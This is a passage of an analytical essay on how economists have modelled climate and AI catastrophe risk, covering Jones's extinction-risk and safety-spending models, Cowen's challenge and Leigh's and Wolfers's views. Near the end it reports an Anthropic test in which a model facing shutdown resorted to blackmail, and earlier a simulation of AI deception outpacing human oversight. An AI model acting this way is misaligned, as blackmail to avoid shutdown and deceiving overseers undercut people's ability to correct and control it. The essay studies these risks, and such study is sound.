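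Defenders also argue that rejecting the models doesn't avoid the assumptions. Turner prefers "judgment amid uncertainty" and supports reaching zero emissions by 2050 at a cost of 1 or 2 per cent of output. Anyone who accepts that cost has judged how bad warming would be and how much future people matter, but hasn't written those judgments down for others to check. Wagner, Anthoff and colleagues (2021), in *Eight priorities for calculating the social cost of carbon*, want modellers to state every assumption openly, including ethical ones. This is a strong reply to Turner but a weaker one to Pindyck, who worries that a minister will see only the final figure and take it for a measurement.

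### Repairing the models

The remaining defence is that modellers can fix the models' faults. EDHEC Climate Institute's *What integrated assessment models can tell us about asset prices* concedes that critics were right about the early versions of DICE, but maintains that modern models justify limiting warming to between 1.5 and 2°C. In the United States the repairs began in 2015, when, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* describes, officials asked the National Academies to review their methods. The reviewers' 2017 report recommended changes to the damage functions, the climate science, the discounting and the treatment of uncertainty, which covered most of Pindyck's complaints.

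Kevin Rennert and colleagues followed much of this advice in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022). They replaced single forecasts of population, growth and emissions with probability distributions, linked the discount rate to economic growth, and estimated damage separately for farming, health, energy use and coasts. Their average was $185 a tonne, more than three times the official figure at the time. They also reported a 90 per cent range of $44 to $413, which at least shows how uncertain the estimate is.

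Critics therefore replaced some of the invented damage curves with new evidence and some of the single guesses with ranges. They also added expert surveys, but as an input to the models rather than the substitute for them that Pindyck wanted. The appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, an earlier paper from the same project, lists the questions the team asked experts about future growth and emissions.

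The more radical proposals had less effect. American analysts still estimate the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, not the average Pindyck proposed, and they did not adopt Britain's target-based prices. Their calculation still leaves out failures in credit markets, networks and research. It also mostly leaves out catastrophe, since the four kinds of damage that Rennert and colleagues count do not include war or social collapse. Some of that team's 300-year projections of economic growth made the future look implausibly rich or poor, so they censored the extremes.

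## How economists have responded to AI risk

Economists counted AI among possible catastrophes long before any of them modelled it. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, listed superintelligent machines alongside asteroids, bioterrorism and global warming. He called for cost-benefit analysis of such dangers. Weitzman and Nordhaus each mentioned AI briefly when they argued about fat tails.

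Nordhaus came back to the subject in 2015 with a working paper on whether the world was approaching an economic "singularity", after which better computers would make growth accelerate sharply. He reasoned that if it were close, productivity growth should already be speeding up and owners of capital should be taking a growing share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, so he concluded that the singularity was not near. The paper was about growth, as most economic work on AI has been since.

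### Cowen asks for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, held people who fear AI to the standard of climate research. In April 2023 he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for the leading refereed paper that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI is high. It offered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which met his criteria. Cowen had also asked people who ought to know, and one said there were "zero" such papers. In the Marginal Revolution post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he argued that if the chance of disaster were 99 per cent, or even 30, somebody should be able to model how it would happen. He accepted that the lack of such a paper did not prove the fears wrong.

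A month later, Cowen repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him comparing AI with COVID and climate change, for which anyone can look up the models, judge them and check them against data. For AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done". In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) also argues that people worried about AI are too ready to give the state power to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

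Cowen's comparison conflates two kinds of model. Climate economists took their account of how carbon dioxide warms the planet from physicists, who had tested it. They added the damage function themselves, and Pindyck accused them of making it up. Cowen was asking for the equivalent of the physics, which economists are not the obvious people to supply. Still, he had a point, because a written model, unlike a list of worrying arguments, shows which assumption produces the alarming result.

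Some readers took up the challenge. One built a simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception overtakes human oversight. According to this reader, Cowen agreed that the simulation was interesting but not evidence. Another pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the danger into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. The result is very sensitive to the probability given to each step. With six steps, raising the chance of each, given the ones before, from 60 to 80 per cent raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 26 per cent. A third reader thought any mathematics at this stage would only give the appearance of knowledge that nobody has, which is close to Pindyck's complaint about the climate models.

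### Jones and those who followed

The best-known economic model of AI catastrophe does not meet Cowen's challenge either. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, circulated *The A.I. Dilemma* in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024. Jones takes the probability of extinction as given and asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

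A prominent journal published this work quickly, but climate economics had a similar start. The *American Economic Review* printed Nordhaus's short article on carbon dioxide in 1977, only two years after his first paper on the subject. Few other economists took up the subject over the next decade.

Some other economists have also taken up AI risk. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates much of American economists' unpublished work, held a conference for the volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Jones presented his estimate of how much to spend on reducing the risk, and Chevalier responded with the comparison to asteroid defence. Joshua Gans, a University of Toronto economist who attended, noticed that quite a few participants thought superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and that those participants were more likely than the others to come from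 Silicon Valley.

In the summer of 2026 Jones reached a wider audience with *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which carries essays for economists outside their own specialities. Jones (2026) argues that AI could well speed up growth, but that "weak links" will delay the speed-up. An economy needs many different tasks done, and the slow ones hold back the rest. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

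Weak links limit how much AI can raise growth, but they increase the danger because an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would do little for growth, but it could help somebody hack the financial system or a virology lab. The harm could therefore arrive before most of the benefit. With fossil fuels, the benefit came first, and economists spent decades arguing about how much to discount the harm that followed.

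The journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, recommended the essay on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), and used it to argue that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making all of it free would have a limited effect, and in one of Jones's illustrative calculations even replacing all cognitive labour raises output by only 19 per cent. Taylor also described what AI might do for health, but left out the essay's point about hackers and virology labs. A reader who knew the essay only from this post would think it reassuring, though a blog post has to leave something out, and one post is weak evidence about a profession.

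In May 2026, Andrew Leigh gave a lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, on why economists have neglected extinction risk. He thinks they have avoided the subject because their tools suit small changes, risks they can price, and outcomes within a familiar range. Insurers can price fire cover because they know that about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year. Extinction has no such record from which to estimate the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks with known odds.

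Leigh then lists reasons why governments spend too little on survival. Stavins gave some of the same reasons, such as free-riding between countries, for weak climate policy. Leigh adds that future people cannot vote or buy insurance, that companies keep the profits from more capable technology while the benefits of making it safe go partly to their rivals, and that politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. He also treats risk as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity, so faster innovation can make people safer if enough of it goes into defence. He wants economists to ask how each new technology affects the chance of extinction.

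His lecture is also evidence against part of his explanation. He analyzes AI risk well using externalities, public goods and a standard welfare sum, so unsuitable tools can't be the whole reason economists have neglected it. Many economists may doubt that AI will become powerful enough to threaten everyone, in which case better tools would not change their minds.

Justin Wolfers, of the University of Michigan, is among the best-known economists to write about AI risk for the general public. On 23 September 2026 he published *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, which applied costs, benefits and utility functions to AI safety. Five days later, a reader's question prompted him to consider whether America could afford guardrails when so much of its economy depends on AI. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) answered that people should get more comfortable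 with losing the money bet on AI, because it comes to only a year or two of economic growth, while he put the stakes in the quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

At $10 million per life, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so a 1 per cent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. A total in the quintillions would require counting future generations or using a higher value for each life. Applying an American value of a statistical life to everyone on Earth is crude, but investors' losses would still be small by comparison if the total were a hundred times too high.

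### Four sentences about jobs

Far more economists have signed a statement about a different concern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement in July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

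PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* prints all four sentences of the statement. According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. This could bring risks, "including large-scale job displacement", and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. The statement therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards helping people.

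Job loss is the only risk named in the statement. The words "including" and "guardrails" leave room for others, but the statement does not mention fears of mass death. The organisers' comments were about prosperity, the concentration of wealth and the speed of change. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extinction for years, but even his comment was only about the economy and the danger of leaving most citizens behind.

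The signatories' range of views probably explains some of this. Axios names Paul Krugman, on the left, and Cowen, usually placed on the right, as signatories, and the opening of a Cato Institute podcast adds Joseph Stiglitz. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said he has never been convinced AI will "rise up and destroy the world". He and many others might well not have signed a statement that mentioned extinction. The text is therefore good evidence of what economists can agree on, but weaker evidence of what each fears. It was also vaguer than the 1997 climate statement, which at least proposed carbon taxes or auctioned permits.

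Even job losses were a fairly new worry for economists. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) described their earlier scepticism about AI's impact as "bordering on dismissiveness". In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, taken about a month before the statement and reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three gains. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate known for doubting large productivity gains from AI, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. Economists have studied employment for a century and still disagreed about how AI would affect it, so they were unlikely to agree on extinction.

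### Replacing one risk with another

In September 2026 some current and former employees of Anthropic wrote publicly that they believed AI might kill everyone, and newspapers took up the story. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls leading economists, covered it in a weekly column on financial markets. The column, Duncan Weldon's *AI Risks* (2026), opens with one paragraph on extinction. Weldon notes that cynics can see why AI companies would talk up the power of their products before selling shares to the public. He then turns to other AI risks that he says few people can ignore, whether or not they take extinction seriously. These are overvalued shares, complicated financing and an economy that depends too much on a few companies. He quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8 per cent of American output in 2026 to 2.8 per cent in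 2028.

Other economists made similar moves that month. Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate who studies political institutions, warned that people might discover AI's potential for harm only after it was too late to avert it. The harm he examines in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) is a concentration of global power that could undermine political institutions. In *The Big Whine*, Baker (2026) accepts that AI could conceivably cause extinction but rates nuclear war as far more likely. He then discusses disasters that would ruin the company responsible without ending humanity.

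Economists tend to swap an unfamiliar risk for a familiar one, but they do this in two ways, with very different effects. Jones and Wolfers translate extinction into economic terms by putting a monetary value on the lives at stake, and the risk stays enormous. Weldon replaces extinction with a separate problem, a fall in share prices. In climate economics, the first approach caused the trouble, because modellers left out war and mass migration when they turned warming into a percentage of output.

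Economists have decent reasons for writing about the familiar risk. Weldon's column is about markets, and he knows more about share prices than about whether engineers can control a superintelligent system. Concentrated power could itself be a catastrophe. Economists may also be following the public. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of people worried about losing jobs to AI and 27 per cent about AI systems going rogue. The essay recommends beginning with everyday concerns, because climate campaigners led with global disaster for years and often produced denial and helplessness.

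More recently, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests that people who worry AI could cause extinction spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. He observes that few if any of them do. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that betting against the market makes no sense for someone who thinks AI will probably enrich the economy but might kill everyone, because the bet would lose in the first case and nobody would be left to collect in the second. Cowen replied that in many of the bad scenarios, a crisis would cause shares to crash well before everyone died.

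That reply is effective against people who expect a slow disaster with plenty of warning. But suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it would come without a market crash first. The options then pay off in only 1 per cent of futures, and their price may already reflect a higher chance than that of an ordinary crash. The same person still has an excellent reason to support safety research, because it lowers the risk. Weitzman's insurance was also meant to lower the risk, whereas an option only pays out after a catastrophe has begun. The writer Matthew Yglesias made a simpler point in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). The investment advice he had heard from people worried about safety was mostly to buy, including shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and it had paid off well.

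### Whether journals publish the work

Nobody appears to have counted economics articles on AI catastrophe as Oswald and Stern counted those on climate change. Counting them would be harder, because "AI" now appears in papers on many subjects and "risk" appears in most finance papers, so someone would have to read thousands of abstracts to find the relevant articles.

One case suggests why the number might be small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, covers futures that range from explosive growth to extinction. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Journals rejected the paper seven times without sending it to referees. When a journal did send it out, the referees complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support, although the paper's main conclusion does not depend on any particular probability.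 Journals reject good and bad papers alike, so this proves little about the field. But it complicates Cowen's demand for refereed models before he would take the risk more seriously, because these referees wanted data that could exist only after a catastrophe.

Harford (2026) shares their complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*, which asks why people who find the subject confusing don't "just make up a number", and mentions an Anthropic researcher who had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. Pindyck had much the same objection to damage functions, but still recommended a carbon tax.

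### What economists would do

Jones, Leigh and Wolfers would spend more on AI safety or accept slower progress in exchange for it. Their argument rests more on the size of the potential loss than on confidence that it will happen. Wolfers says he is usually the one telling everyone to calm down.

Other economists would slow adoption. In a 2024 article, Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for introducing a transformative technology gradually while society learns what harm it does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose limited trials. Under some assumptions, the people in Growiec and Prettner's model would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. Myerson thinks the countries that adopt AI first most need deliberate caution.

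Baker suggests, at least as a test of sincerity, that executives who believe their own warnings should close their companies. He compares them to a fertiliser maker that discovers its product causes cancer and keeps producing it. But a fertiliser maker can take its own carcinogen off the market by stopping sales, while an AI company that closes may just leave the race to its rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms keep racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Staying open therefore doesn't prove that the executives are lying, though they may still be insincere.

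Taylor's view that AI's effects will be modest may be the most comfortable one for an economist. But it is a claim about output, so a reader can accept it and still worry about hackers and virology labs.

Gans doubts the extinction story itself, on economic grounds. He starts from the fact that nobody is slowing AI down, which he attributes to how much money it makes. He takes the case for extinction to be that a superintelligent system would kill people because it feared they would destroy it. He argues that people have no reason to destroy something so valuable to them, so the system would have nothing to fear and no motive to kill unless AI first lost its economic value.

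This is a fair reply to one version of the danger, and trade does give two parties a reason to leave each other alone. But the argument applies to fewer cases than Gans suggests. A system might harm people because it wants resources for some other goal, without fearing them. People's safety would then depend on their value to the system, and Gans argues only that the system is valuable to people. The value of AI in general also doesn't protect any particular AI, because companies retire old models when better ones arrive. The model that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test faced shutdown at a company that had found a use for it. Even if people had no intention of switching a system off, they could not easily prove that they would never change their minds.

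Gans still calls it vital to take the risk seriously. He also wants more attention to the misuse of AI by people, which he expects to become dangerous well before a superintelligence considers what to do about humanity.

### Three predictions from the climate record

No economist seems to have published a forecast of how the profession will treat AI catastrophe based on how it treated climate change. The nearest academic work is by two law professors, Wiener and Rowell (2025), whose *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* considers the lessons of climate change policy for AGI. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* appeared in *Resources*, the magazine of a research institute long known for environmental economics. Both are about what governments should do, not how economists behave. The predictions below are therefore mostly inferences,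 although some people believe parts of them.

The gloomiest prediction is that neglect and understatement will repeat. Referees still prefer data, young economists still need to please referees, and professors still leave unfamiliar subjects to specialists. Economists would then measure AI's effects on wages and share prices, because those can be measured, and leave catastrophe out of their totals, as climate models left out war and social collapse. Several people, including Leigh, already see the neglect. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision". Joel Becker, in *Economists, mobilize*, compares talking to economists about AI with arriving at Heathrow in March 2020 in gloves and a mask and watching his family laugh. But they are describing the present, and none of them bases the argument on the history of climate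 economics. If the prediction is right, a count in the early 2030s should find many articles on AI and jobs in the leading journals and very few on catastrophe, and estimates of the harm should keep rising, as Nordhaus's did.

The hopeful prediction is that economists will handle AI risk better than they handled climate change because the tools now exist. In 1975 Nordhaus could not estimate the damage from warming. Jones could start with the value of a statistical life and a standard utility function, and Leigh could draw on Weitzman's fat tails and on Martin and Pindyck's work on multiple catastrophes. The early results also look different. Nordhaus's first version of DICE recommended a tax of a few dollars a ton, while economists who model extinction by AI have mostly found that society should spend far more than it does on reducing the risk. That suggests the profession could neglect AI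 risk, with only a handful of economists ever modeling it, and still not understate it. Nobody named here makes this prediction outright, though Leigh's confidence that economics has something to contribute comes close. The evidence against it is that economists had most of the tools for climate change by the late 1990s, and twenty years later Oswald and Stern still found only 57 articles on the subject.

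The remaining view is that the two cases are too different for one to predict the other. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives most of the reasons. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, but only a few companies and perhaps a dozen or two governments control advanced AI. The case for restraint is also harder to make for AI, because people claim that it will cure cancer, and nobody claimed that of fossil fuels. Climate scientists had built a consensus that reassured policymakers, but AI researchers have not. The essay supports this view only in part, since it also draws five lessons from climate for AI.

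These differences concern the risk, but the gloomy prediction is about economists, whose journals and careers work much as they did before. A difference makes climate economics a poor guide only if it changes what economists do. The speed of AI progress might do that. Climate economists had decades to raise their damage estimates as evidence came in, but economists studying AI risk may not get that chance if AI becomes radically more powerful within ten years, as the July statement allows. Another difference that might change what economists do is that AI already matters to those who study growth, wages and competition, as climate change for a long time did not. That gives many more of them a reason to learn how the technology works, but also plenty to write about without addressing catastrophe.

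## Models of how much AI risk to accept and how much to spend

Jones's 2024 paper models people choosing whether to use AI, which could make them far richer or kill everyone. In his 2025 model, AI arrives whatever they do, and they choose how much to spend on making it safer. Other economists have asked whether to adopt AI slowly, hurry through the dangerous period or refuse the technology altogether.

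### Whether to take the gamble

In the simplest version, people decide how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount for ever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where T is the number of years, δ (delta) is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today and u is the utility function from the first section. One more year adds g to consumption but puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ. People should therefore stop when

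v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American v is about 6 today, and g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, that takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, 40 years of use and a 33 per cent chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, and nobody should switch the AI on under either utility function.

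Jones's fuller model has a single moment of danger. If people refuse AI, consumption keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. If they accept it and survive, consumption grows at 10 per cent. With risk aversion of 2 and today's consumption set to 1, welfare is

W = 7 / (r + m) − 1 / (r + m + g)

Here r is time preference minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1 per cent, and m is the death rate, also 1 per cent. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were always at the ceiling of utility, which is 7. The second is how far they fall short of it. Without AI, W is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the largest acceptable risk is

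1 − 325 / 341.7 = 4.9 per cent

The 2023 working paper gives these cutoffs:

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The cutoff drops so sharply between the first two rows because a risk aversion of 2 puts a ceiling on utility. People who refuse AI already have 325 points out of a possible 350, so even infinite wealth cannot add more than 25. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the same calculation gives 350 points without AI and 550 with it.

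Jones later published a revised version of the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In a talk published by the San Francisco Fed as *Chad Jones* (2025), he gave the cutoffs as 33 per cent with logarithmic utility, 2 per cent with risk aversion of 2, and 0.5 per cent with risk aversion of 3. He said he would never take a one in three chance of killing everyone, so his own preferences could not be logarithmic.

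Longer lives raise the cutoff again. An AI that can make the economy grow by 10 per cent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halves the death rate, r + m falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and the first term of W rises from 350 to 467. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit this gain, because people gain years rather than goods. Even someone already at the ceiling would accept a risk of 25 per cent, since 1.5 is three-quarters of 2. Someone who only wants to stay alive is as averse to dying from cancer as to dying from AI. Jones was surprised that this reasoning might move him from accepting a risk of half a per cent to accepting one of 25 per cent.

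But the model compares having AI now with never having it. In the model, a year's delay adds half a percentage point to each person's chance of dying from ordinary causes. The delay therefore saves more of the people now alive than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones grants that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered further.

In *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden adds a pause to Jones's simpler model. Six months of safety work during the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause raises welfare, by up to 3.3 per cent, only if utility flattens slowly as consumption rises and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the other cases, welfare falls slightly because the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety. Unlike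 Jones's model, Houlden's also lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year after people switch the AI off. In one case, this shortens the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

A government could slow AI without stopping it, but the delay may be shorter than expected. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long AI takes to reach a given capability when companies devote a fixed share of their computing power to research. Suppose computing power grows by 50 per cent a year and progress is proportional to the amount used. Halving the research share then delays a milestone five years away by only about 16 months, because computing power keeps growing.

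The assumption of 10 per cent growth is optimistic. In slides from February 2026, Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly", because of the weak links described earlier. If AI raised growth to only 4 per cent, the 4.9 per cent cutoff in the table would fall to 2.5 per cent.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 model has a period of about ten years that ends with a single chance of extinction. People divide their income, y, between consumption and safety so as to maximize

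u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where x is spending on safety, δ(x) is the risk of extinction given that spending, and βV is the discounted value of the rest of their lives. One more dollar for safety costs them the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c), and slightly reduces the chance of losing βV. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives Jones's rule:

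s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c) × c)

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and η (eta) is the effectiveness of that spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Under the rule, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal η times the risk times the value of life.

For a rough answer, Jones uses inputs that he considers low. He assumes that 1 per cent more spending reduces the risk by 0.01 per cent of itself, and that the risk is 1 per cent. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Then

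0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so he concludes that spending 1.8 per cent of GDP could be justified.

In reality the effectiveness of spending changes as people spend more. Jones represents this with a hazard function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can eliminate a share φ (phi) of that risk, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ is a half, so no amount of money can bring the risk below 0.5 per cent. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part, lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The baseline also sets risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future people.

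With these numbers, the optimum is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
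| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including starting risks from 0 to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, about half the baseline, because in many runs the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend is zero.

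Jones gives an approximate test for when to spend nothing. It multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to remove the avoidable risk completely, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if spending is a fifth as effective or the starting risk is a tenth as large.

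A simple check suggests these optimal shares are too high for the risks Jones assumes. In the baseline, someone who consumes $56,000 a year gives up 15.8 per cent of it for ten years, or about $88,000. In return, their risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 because Jones values the rest of their life at $7.5 million by then. The mismatch seems to arise because his equation includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

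Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten. At a 1 per cent risk, the best amount to spend is then zero, so Jones's large budgets no longer follow from that cautious guess. A starting risk of 5 per cent justifies spending 8.3 per cent of GDP, and a risk of 10 per cent justifies 15.8 per cent. Those two risks are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, so anyone who accepts the researchers' estimates can still accept Jones's large budgets.

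Jones's practical proposal is much smaller and easier to defend. He would spend about $100 billion a year in the United States, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, and guesses that companies now spend perhaps $1 billion. The proposal would cost about $300 per American each year. At a value of $7.5 million per life, that is worth spending if it lowers each American's risk of dying by about 1 in 25,000, for example from 1 per cent to 0.996 per cent. Jones's baseline hazard function implies only about a third of that effect, but the effectiveness it assumes is a guess, and the first few billion dollars may well achieve more than the function implies.

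### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports his estimates by pointing to the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He suspects that AI is at least as dangerous, yet spending on AI safety is far below 4 per cent of GDP.

The pandemic precedent shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a small chance of death, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on AI risk. The 0.3 per cent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, while the value of the precautions depends on how many more would have died without them. Some of the output was lost to disruption that nobody chose. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves and their families, whereas safety research protects everyone whether they pay or not, so governments would probably have to collect the money. The pandemic was also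 short, and its cost spread over the ten years of Jones's model comes to 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, much closer to his $100 billion than to his baseline.

Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was brief and that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount, but he argues that it was probably too low. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44 per cent. But that calculation also uses the value of a statistical life, so it is not independent evidence for the AI estimate.

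### Waiting, hurrying or refusing

Acemoglu and Lensman base their case for gradual adoption on learning, which Jones's models leave out. They find that delay can be best if the harm is hard to reverse. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and worth $100, and a 10 per cent chance of doing $500 of harm. Adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = $40 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe but reduce the benefit by $10, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = $81. But if people could withdraw the technology after only $50 of harm, adopting it now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85, which is better than waiting. Extinction can't be reversed, so waiting is valuable if it teaches people anything about the danger.

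Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner show that waiting can also be risky, because some dangerous technology already exists. Most models of this trade-off assume that a world without further progress is perfectly safe, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Suppose existing technology carries a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction every year until people invent a reliable defence. At the present pace, the defence takes 100 years and the total risk is 39 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the defence takes 50 years and the total risk is 22 per cent.

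Growth can also make people safer by making them richer. In the 2024 version of the model, as Growiec and Prettner write it, the hazard function is

m = m̄ × C^ε × x^β

where m is the yearly risk, C is consumption, x is the share of output that people keep for themselves and do not give up for safety, and m̄, ε and β are constants. Growth raises the risk through C. But richer people value extra consumption less, so they give up a larger share of output for safety, and x falls. Risk therefore rises at first and later declines. Humanity has a chance of surviving in the long run only if x approaches zero fast enough.

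This argument for speed has limits, some of which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) separates the risk of staying at a given level of technology from the risk of moving to the next. Going faster shortens exposure to the first risk. But if each new experiment carries its own risk, running the same experiments sooner leaves the second risk unchanged, and if running twice as many experiments a year more than doubles the yearly risk, going faster increases it. Much of the fear about AI concerns this second risk, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result does not settle whether AI companies should speed up.

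Wealth also reduces risk only if somebody uses it to improve safety, which might not happen in a society whose companies are racing. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The link between wealth and safety also depends on how modellers value consumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives each unit of AI services the same value no matter how many units people already have, so growth by itself does not make safety more valuable.

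Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask when an ideal planner would refuse transformative AI. They assume that the AI takes over economic decisions and then either serves people well or kills everyone at once. Without AI, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent and the discount rate is 1 per cent, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 40 per cent chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept a chance of only about 6 in a million.

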